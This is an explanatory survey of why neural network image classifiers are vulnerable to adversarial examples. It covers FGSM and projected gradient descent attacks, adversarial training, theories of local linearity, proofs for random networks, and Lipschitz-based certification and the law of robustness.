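# Why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples: explanations and theoretical limits

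## Adversarial examples and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then mislabels the photograph, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied the effect in image classifiers since 2013. They know a lot about how to produce it and less about how to reduce it, but they do not agree on why it happens.

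### Terms and measures

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so a misclassified input has a negative margin. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. Standard training uses only unaltered examples.

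An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input x, within a stated size limit, that an attacker chooses to make the model wrong on x + δ. If it works, x + δ is an adversarial example. Most of the literature measures the size of δ with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a bound on it limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels change. The threat model specifies the allowed changes, usually all those of size up to ε in one of these norms.

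The most common dataset for testing is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total, scaled here to between 0 and 1. The usual threat model is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which means each colour value may change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, about 3% of the range. If all 3,072 values change by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74, whereas the ℓ2 distance between two images of random pixels is roughly 23.

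Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can check every point in a 3,072-dimensional region, so experimenters run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the resulting figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might lower it.

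### Attacks and the main defence

Two groups arrived at adversarial examples in 2013 from different directions. Biggio, Corona and colleagues came from computer security and wanted to know how easily malware could evade a learned detector. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013) describes their attack, which changes a malicious sample step by step along the gradient that lowers its "malicious" score. Whenever the sample moves beyond a set distance from the original, the attack projects it back to within that distance.

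They tested the attack on PDF files, which the detectors represented as keyword counts. They allowed only additions, because removing content tends to break a file. A linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted keyword counts, almost always classified malicious files as harmless after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked nearly as well when it was designed using a substitute detector trained on 100 samples.

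Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade in these experiments because the attack's gradient descent stalled. Far from the decision boundary, the network's output was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled samples towards known harmless files, the attack succeeded much more often. A model can look robust simply because the attack got stuck, and this has misled people many times since.

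In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and demonstrated them in image recognition. For a correctly classified image x and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the change r of smallest ℓ2 length that makes the network assign that label to x + r. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser. One of the networks they tested was AlexNet, a leading network of the time for classifying the large ImageNet photo collection. It labelled every picture in a randomly chosen set "ostrich" after changes that are very hard to see.

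The usual attack today is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random perturbation in the allowed set S, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to S if the step has left it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write one step as

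δ ← proj_S( δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(f(x + δ), y)) ),

where L is the loss, f the network and y the correct label. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.)

Adversarial training is a defence that trains the model on perturbed examples, recomputing them against the model as it learns. Formally, it looks for parameters θ that minimise the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the largest loss that any perturbation δ in S can cause. A few steps of projected gradient descent approximate that largest loss. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of size 2/255 and estimate that each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

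### The size of the gap on CIFAR-10

Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy has 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy considerably. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. It lists the 2018 network of Madry and colleagues, an early landmark of adversarial training, at 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. On 2 April 2026 its top entry was a 2024 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. That network has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

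The top of the leaderboard has barely changed since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the same network first, and *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust models in this category, published from 2018 to 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting models, and papers that never reached the leaderboard could report higher numbers.

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack can lower it. MeanSparse, a RobustBench entry that modifies the leading network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. An older defence, k-Winners-Take-All, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under an adapted attack.

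### What there is to explain

An explanation must first account for how common adversarial examples are and how small a change can produce them. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example close to every sample they tried, on every network they studied. For AlexNet, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. An explanation therefore has to cover ordinary images that the network classifies confidently, not just a few borderline ones.

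Yet random noise has little effect on the same networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy on its own training images to zero with perturbations of average size 0.065. Gaussian noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on only 4.3% of the images. The network is therefore vulnerable in particular directions, which random sampling almost never hits but which can be found quickly by following the gradient. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might form pockets that are extremely improbable but dense, as the rational numbers are dense among the reals, so that one lies near almost every test image. They said they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

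A perturbation made for one model can also fool another that was trained separately, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations just large enough to fool the first network gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they scaled the same perturbations up from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%. At the larger size, a network with a different design trained on the first half failed on 98%. Two networks with no training images in common therefore still share some of the directions in which they are vulnerable, and the overlap is far larger when they share training data. This is hard to explain if adversarial examples are accidents of one training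 run.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found single perturbations, called universal perturbations, that each fool a network on most natural images. The term can be confusing because Szegedy and colleagues had already called adversarial examples "somewhat universal", meaning that the same examples often fool different models, including models trained on different data.

To a person, the perturbations look meaningless. Biggio and colleagues altered images of a 3 so that a linear classifier reliably took them for 7s, but the altered images resembled a 7 only weakly. With standard networks on photographs, the magnified difference between the original and altered images generally looks like static. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph and adjusted it until a network was over 90% confident of a class. The results still looked like noise to people, except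 with the most robust networks, which produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for some classes.

The last fact to explain is that adversarial training works only partly. It raises accuracy under attack from 0% to over 70%, so the weakness cannot be a fixed property of neural networks as such. But after years of work and hundreds of millions of extra images, the best listed model still fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack, even though it classifies 94% correctly without an attack. A satisfactory theory should explain both the large gain and the remaining failures.

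### How robust are people?

Many arguments in this field use human vision as a benchmark, on the premise that adversarial examples do not fool people and so it must be possible to resist them. The premise is mostly right, but the known exceptions have grown over the years. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) fooled people with images made to attack ordinary networks, but only when viewing time was limited. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also report effects on people, using images of higher resolution than CIFAR-10's. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) fooled people with small ℓ2 perturbations to ImageNet photographs, and did so more easily when the network they attacked had been robustly trained. In those cases, extra viewing time did not always help.

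Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack images that fool their best network. They estimate that people would score only about 90% at ε = 8/255. They think that in roughly a tenth of cases the attack changes what the picture shows, so the original label no longer fits, and they call these images invalid. If this is correct, a model that agreed with people on every image would still score about 90% on the benchmark, and the gap between the best network and human performance is nearer 16 points than 26. In their scaling analysis of adversarial training, accuracy also levels off near 90%.

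The comparison between people and networks is unequal, though, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient exactly but can't do this for a human visual system. The experiments on people therefore all test perturbations transferred from a network, which is a weaker kind of attack. People's accuracy against a perturbation designed for their own visual system could be lower than 90%, and no one knows by how much. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that perturbations that reduce a standard network's accuracy to 0% barely affect people's accuracy, at least when they have time to look.

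### Four possibilities

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, sorted the possible reasons why every known learning algorithm produces vulnerable classifiers into four, which they regard as mutually exclusive:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. The data would suffice, but identifying the classifier takes too much computation.
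4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They count human vision as evidence against the first possibility, while granting that people make some errors. Their theorems address the second and third. They argue that robust learning need not take many more examples, and they construct a task on which it is computationally infeasible for a broad class of algorithms. People who build defences are relying on the fourth. The rise from 44% to nearly 74% on CIFAR-10 is some evidence for it, but the leading network also used far more training images than the early ones, so the rise is also consistent with the second possibility.

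The four possibilities in the list concern whether anyone could obtain a robust classifier, not why standard training produces such a fragile one. A theory can correctly explain that fragility without settling which possibility holds. Likewise, a proof that robust classifiers do or don't exist would not explain why two networks trained on different images fail in the same directions.

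## Local linearity, and proofs for random networks

Szegedy and colleagues (2013) suspected that pockets of adversarial inputs exist and attributed them to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued nearly the opposite, that networks fail because they behave too much like linear functions.

### Many small changes that add up

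Their argument starts with a linear score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where x holds the d pixel values and w holds one weight per pixel. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker increases the score most by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε, so η = ε·sign(w). Each pixel then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total shift is εmd, where m is the average absolute weight. If the signs of the pixel changes were random instead, about half of the contributions would be negative and most of the total would cancel. The remaining shift would typically be about ε√(w₁² + … + w_d²), which grows only as √d.

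For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072. Suppose every weight has absolute value 0.01 and ε = 8/255. A perturbation whose signs match those of the weights shifts the score by about 0.96, while one with random signs typically shifts it by about 0.017. The first shift is larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. This is why a tiny change can be enough to alter the prediction, while random noise of the same size does almost nothing.

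Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build deep networks to be nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Units that can saturate, such as sigmoids, usually operate in their near-linear range.

The linear view also offers an explanation for transfer. If the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact endpoint, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and two models with similar learned weights will fail in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST by giving adversarial examples made for a deep network to a linear classifier and to an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned centre. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same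 wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. They concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer, though not the only one.

### The fast gradient sign method

The same reasoning gives a very cheap attack. Let L(x) be the loss at image x with its correct label. For a small change η,

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η·∇L(x).

The right-hand side is a linear function of η, and the gradient ∇L(x) plays the part of the weights. The best perturbation with no entry larger than ε is therefore

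η = ε·sign(∇L(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient computation, whereas the optimiser used by Szegedy and colleagues needed many. Projected gradient descent repeats essentially the same step at a smaller size.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM caused error rates of 99.9% in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a deep network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is a large change, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the digits. On a rescaled version of CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the images. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the MNIST examples, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that more nonlinear models can at least have lower confidence on unfamiliar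 inputs. When they tried to train deeper models of that kind, every one that resisted the perturbations fitted its training data badly.

The success of FGSM is good evidence against adversarial examples lying in isolated pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues followed one image along the FGSM direction and found that the wrong classifications persisted over long, continuous stretches. But FGSM's success is weaker evidence for linearity, because the attack works whenever the loss rises far enough by the time the perturbation reaches size ε, even if the loss curves sharply upwards.

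Comparing FGSM with a stronger attack is more informative. If the loss were exactly linear within the allowed region, a single FGSM step would give the worst possible perturbation, and further steps would gain nothing. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison on CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255. A standard network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under twenty steps of projected gradient descent, so at this distance the linear approximation misses adversarial examples for more than a third of the images.

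Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, wrote an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one linear piece of a ReLU network to the next. They ran it on lines from test images to their FGSM versions. These lines crossed many pieces, typically more than lines of the same length in random directions. The linear explanation could still hold if neighbouring pieces had similar slopes, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error was above 250%. A few images with very small gradients could inflate this average, but it is hard to reconcile with a nearly constant slope.

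### More linear networks turned out more robust

If excessive linearity were the problem, robust networks ought to be less linear. Several groups found the reverse.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss around test images, meaning how fast its gradient changes. A short period of adversarial training reduced it sharply. The fine-tuned network kept 61.0% accuracy under FGSM and 56.9% under the twenty-step attack, so the extra steps now made little difference. To test whether low curvature caused the robustness or was a side effect, they trained networks without adversarial examples and instead penalised changes in the gradient between an image and a nearby point. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this raised the robust accuracy of one network from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. The penalty lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 81.2%.

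Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, turned linearity itself into a training target. They defined γ as the largest gap, over all allowed perturbations δ, between the true loss L(x + δ) and its linear approximation L(x) + δ·∇L(x). It follows that

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ.

The first term on the right is the damage that the linear argument predicts, and γ covers the rest. Penalising both terms gave 52.81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the adversarial training methods tested under the same attacks. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255 it reached 47.0%, against 39.7% for adversarial training, and training took about a fifth as long. These were leading results in 2019, though the best networks on RobustBench have since far exceeded the CIFAR-10 figure.

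Qin and colleagues also tested adversarial training with weaker attacks. With one or two gradient steps per image, γ rose to around 10, and robust accuracy under a strong attack was 0.0%. With four steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was 45.91%. Training with only one or two steps had made the loss around the images so jagged that short attacks missed errors that a strong attack still found. This casts doubt on an early result by Goodfellow and colleagues, who used FGSM for adversarial training on MNIST. They reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but did not report the error rate under a stronger attack.

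These experiments rule out the claim that linearity by itself makes networks fragile, but they don't separate the effect of a constant slope from that of a small one. The loss they use, cross-entropy, is a curved function of the class scores, so it can be nearly linear around an image only if the scores barely change there. Qin and colleagues derived a version of this, showing that, up to an approximation error, |δ·∇L(x)| is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. Reducing γ therefore reduces the slope as well. Consistent with this, a network trained with a penalty on γ alone still reached 44.50% robust accuracy. The 2014 argument still holds as a claim about steepness, because small slopes over thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the output.

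### Does high dimension make things worse?

Steepness matters only relative to the score the attacker has to overcome. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that Goodfellow and colleagues had left this out. The shift w·η grows in proportion to the dimension d, but so does the original score w·x, provided that the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions. The ratio of the two therefore doesn't depend on d.

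They checked this with linear classifiers that told handwritten 3s from 7s, once at 28 × 28 pixels and once with the images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing errors on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many dimensions barely helped the attacker.

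Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and to weight the pixels on the right about equally. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the black half mid-grey, which anyone can see. A change of 8/255 per pixel covers about 6% of that distance, however many pixels there are.

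Tanay and Griffin lastly compared what the perturbations look like. Those for linear classifiers on MNIST are visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, while those for deep networks on photographs are invisible and look like static. They concluded that the linear case is a different and milder phenomenon, and proposed that the decision boundary of a vulnerable classifier is tilted so that it lies close to the data.

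The objection is right about these examples, but it depends on the weights lining up with the images. Suppose the weights have size 0.01, as before, and an image's 3,072 values, measured from mid-grey, are all +0.5 or −0.5. If every weight has the same sign as its pixel, the score is about 15.4, and the attacker's shift of 0.96 is harmless. If the signs are unrelated, the score is typically about 0.28 in size, and the same shift is enough to reverse its sign. In the second case the score grows only as √d while the shift grows as d, so high dimension favours the attacker. A linear classifier is therefore vulnerable when high dimension is combined with poorly aligned weights, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed that "sufficient dimensionality" was enough.

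Neural networks begin training with random weights. Standard initialisation makes these weights smaller as the number of inputs d grows, with a typical size of 1/√d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attacker who changes each input by ε can therefore shift the output by ε·d·(1/√d) = ε√d, rather than by an amount proportional to d. The paper then proves that the same √d growth holds at initialisation for a wide class of ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional, almost regardless of architecture.

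Their proof covers only untrained networks, so they ran experiments on trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which adds dimensions but no information, and trained a similar network at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the summed absolute gradient still grew as √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Sufficiently strong adversarial training removed the dependence on dimension, but at that strength it had also begun to reduce clean accuracy.

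This seems to contradict the MNIST result, in which enlarging the images made no difference. The likely reason is a difference in training. The linear classifier's training penalises large weights, which shrinks any that don't help to separate the classes. A network starts with random weights in every direction, and standard training does little to remove those in directions the training data don't cover. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found some support for this. As training went on, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, as if the networks reverted to their initial state away from the points they had been fitted to.

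They also found that the size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly. This need not conflict with the evidence for strong curvature, which came from much larger perturbations. Their ε was 0.5% of the pixel range in one set of experiments and 0.08% in the other, or about 1.3 and 0.2 brightness steps, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 4 and 8. A trained network may well be close to linear over one brightness step but far from linear over eight.

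### Proofs for networks with random weights

If an untrained network has adversarial examples, neither the data nor the training algorithm can have caused them. Mathematicians can also analyse such a network exactly, because they know the distribution of its weights. They have turned the linear argument into a series of theorems about untrained networks. An untrained network's predictions can't meaningfully be called wrong, so the theorems concern how small a change to the input can flip the predicted class, which is given by the sign of the network's single output.

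The most recent result is by Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They consider a convolutional network H with a fixed number of layers, random Gaussian weights at the usual scale, and an input x with no entry larger than 1. The proof has three steps, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output is bounded: |H(x)| ≤ a for some constant a.
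2. The gradient is not small: its length at x is at least some constant C.
3. The gradient barely changes nearby: anywhere within distance 2a/C of x, it differs from the gradient at x by at most C/3.

If H(x) is positive, then by steps 2 and 3, moving from x in the direction opposite to the gradient at x lowers the output at a rate of at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 all the way. After a distance of 2a/C, the output has fallen by at least 4a/3. It started no higher than a, so it is now negative and the predicted class has flipped.

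The distance 2a/C does not depend on the number of entries in the input, d. If most entries are not close to zero, the input has a length of roughly √d, so the change is about 1/√d of that length. For d = 3,072 that is 1.8%, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. No attack can do much better in general, because flipping a random linear score takes a change of this order.

Step 3 proves local linearity, which Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed. It holds because the gradient is spread over many coordinates and none dominates. The hard part of the proof is showing that no convolutional layer can stretch a signal by more than a constant factor. Daniely and Mehalel show this by splitting the layer's input into separate frequencies, which the layer processes independently.

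In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Daniely and Shacham gave the first proof that random networks have adversarial examples close to their inputs. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which every layer is narrower than the one before. The perturbation's size relative to the input is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. They also showed that an attacker who follows the gradient continuously will find the adversarial example. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) that one gradient step is enough for two-layer networks. For smooth activations, they also dropped the narrowing condition and allowed any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d.

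Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to deeper ReLU networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), replacing the requirement that layers narrow with a mild condition on their widths. Montanari and Wu removed the width condition in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022). For two-layer networks with a broad class of activations, they also proved that the relative size of the perturbation goes to zero as the dimension grows, but they needed a further assumption on the activation to say how fast.

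All of these theorems were about fully connected networks, whereas most image classifiers at the time of the early experiments were convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so the entries of its weight matrix are far from independent and the earlier proofs don't carry over directly. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, avoided this problem with a geometric argument about the space of rotations. The result covers ReLU networks of any fixed depth and any width, but it doesn't show how to find the perturbation, and the distance is larger than necessary. The 2026 theorem gives both the one-step attack and the short distance, but it requires that widths don't increase too much from layer to layer and that the activation is smooth, which excludes ReLU. Daniely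 and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for ReLUs.

### From random to trained networks

These theorems would matter little in practice if training removed the vulnerability. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proved that one kind of training doesn't. In lazy training, gradient descent fits a wide enough network to the data while moving each weight only very slightly from its random starting value. Theorists study this regime heavily because they can prove that networks in it learn efficiently and generalise. Wang and colleagues showed that a single gradient step on the input can still fool these networks, so a network can learn a task well and keep the vulnerability it had with random weights.

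The weights of networks in practical use usually move much further from their starting values, and no comparable theorem covers these networks. Of the three steps in the proof, the first is doubtful after ordinary training, which raises the score of the correct class. The second seems to hold on test images, where Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients grow during training. The third requires the gradient to barely change within the perturbation range, and it fails at the usual benchmark sizes, since FGSM did not do nearly as well at 4/255 as twenty smaller steps. It may still hold for changes of one or two brightness levels, which are often enough to fool a standard network. Adversarial training produces networks for which the proof's conclusion is true much less often, so a network that starts with random weights need not stay fragile.

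Transfer is harder to explain with the random-network account. Two fully connected networks with independent random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients, so a small step that flips one network's output should leave the other's nearly unchanged. But perturbations did transfer between the MNIST networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of the data, and random starting weights alone can't explain that.

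## Lipschitz constants, margins and the law of robustness

A Lipschitz constant bounds a trained network's slope at every input, so anyone who knows it can prove that no attack succeeds within a certain distance of an image. The slope at the image alone is not enough for such a proof, because it can change within a few brightness steps.

### From margin to guarantee

The global Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′. A local constant has to satisfy this inequality only for pairs within some distance R of a given input, so it can be much smaller.

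Let M(x) be the margin of a correctly classified image x, and suppose M has Lipschitz constant L. A perturbation δ can lower the margin by at most L‖δ‖, so

M(x + δ) ≥ M(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < M(x)/L, so no perturbation shorter than the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant can change the predicted class. The argument also works with a local constant, but then the guarantee can't extend beyond R.

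With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is 0.2. The largest perturbation in the usual CIFAR-10 threat model has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, almost nine times that radius. To guarantee robustness to it with the same margin, the constant would have to be below about 1.15.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give a version for networks whose whole vector of scores has constant L. In ℓ2, one score can fall while another rises, changing their difference by up to √2·L‖δ‖, so the radius shrinks to M(x)/(√2·L). This radius, which they call a certificate, guarantees that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certificate is large enough. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas testing with attacks gives an upper bound.

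### Why the constant is hard to find

Every network built from standard layers, apart from attention layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant, but training doesn't provide its value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound that takes little compute. The constant is 1 for a ReLU, and for a linear layer it is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input.

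The product is usually far too large, because it is accurate only when every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With a margin of 2, the product would guarantee a radius of only 0.02, while the true constant would guarantee a radius of 2.

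Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind in 2013 and found them very large. Brau and colleagues treat this finding as an early explanation of why nearly identical images can get very different scores. Large upper bounds are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, since the true Lipschitz constants could be much smaller.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of every network. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that efficient algorithms can't guarantee a close estimate either. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating the constant of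 a three-layer ReLU network to within any factor is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, so good estimates may still be possible for particular networks.

### Networks built to have a constant of 1

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the whole network's constant is also at most 1. Many designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which keep the product bound tight because they rotate or reflect their input without changing its length.

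In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this type with up to two billion parameters. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, and the results they quote for BRONet, a 2025 design by Lai and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images added | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.14 | Certified, radius 0.28 | Certified, radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
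| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

These ℓ2 radii are small. A radius of 0.14 covers a change of about two-thirds of a brightness step in every pixel value, and 0.42 covers about two steps, whereas the usual benchmark allows eight. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

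A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't make a network robust by itself, because the certified radius also depends on the margin. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports over 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a network with a constant of 1 and fewer than 3 million parameters. A configuration trained for robustness reached 64.3% certified accuracy, but only 74% clean accuracy.

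### The law of robustness

Standard training doesn't keep the Lipschitz constant small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proposed in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that networks may have too few parameters to be smooth.

Their theorem concerns n training inputs of dimension d, with labels between −1 and 1. The labels are noisy, meaning that the label still varies when the input is fixed, with average variance σ² > 0. The models have p parameters of bounded size. With high probability, every such model f whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − τ satisfies

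Lip(f) ≥ (τ/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. An error below σ² means that the model has fitted some of the noise. Fitting n labels takes only about n parameters, but at that size the constant is at least of order √d. A constant of order 1 requires about nd parameters.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of dimension d = 3,072. For a network with p = 10 million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 3.9. Reducing this to 1 would require about 154 million parameters.

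The constant of 3.9 applies to inputs scaled to a length of about 1, so the benchmark perturbation has to be rescaled before using the margin formula. An image of random pixels, measured from mid-grey, has a length of about 16, and dividing by 16 reduces the perturbation from 1.74 to about 0.11. A model with outputs of ±1 and a Lipschitz constant of 3.9 would be safe against perturbations up to 1/3.9, or about 0.26. On this rough calculation, which ignores the theorem's unspecified constants, a network with 10 million parameters could satisfy the law and still resist perturbations of the benchmark size on its training images. If real networks of that size fail, their Lipschitz constants must be well above the minimum for reasons the law doesn't explain.

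### How the proof works

The proof uses a property called isoperimetry. Inputs of dimension d satisfy it if, for every function with Lipschitz constant L, the output differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. In high dimension, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is therefore almost constant on almost all inputs.

In the simplest case, the labels are random, +1 or −1, and the model must match all of them. If a function f is fixed before the data are drawn, isoperimetry prevents it from outputting +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and −1 on another. At least one of those outputs has probability below roughly exp(−d/L²). About half of the n training points have that label, so the chance that f fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

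For a class of N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most

N·exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²),

which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/log N). A model with p real-valued parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but rounding the parameters to a fine grid leaves a finite number, with log N roughly equal to p. Substituting p for log N gives √(nd/p).

The bound covers every function in the class, so a better training method can't avoid it. Bubeck and Sellke also showed that distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, gains at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

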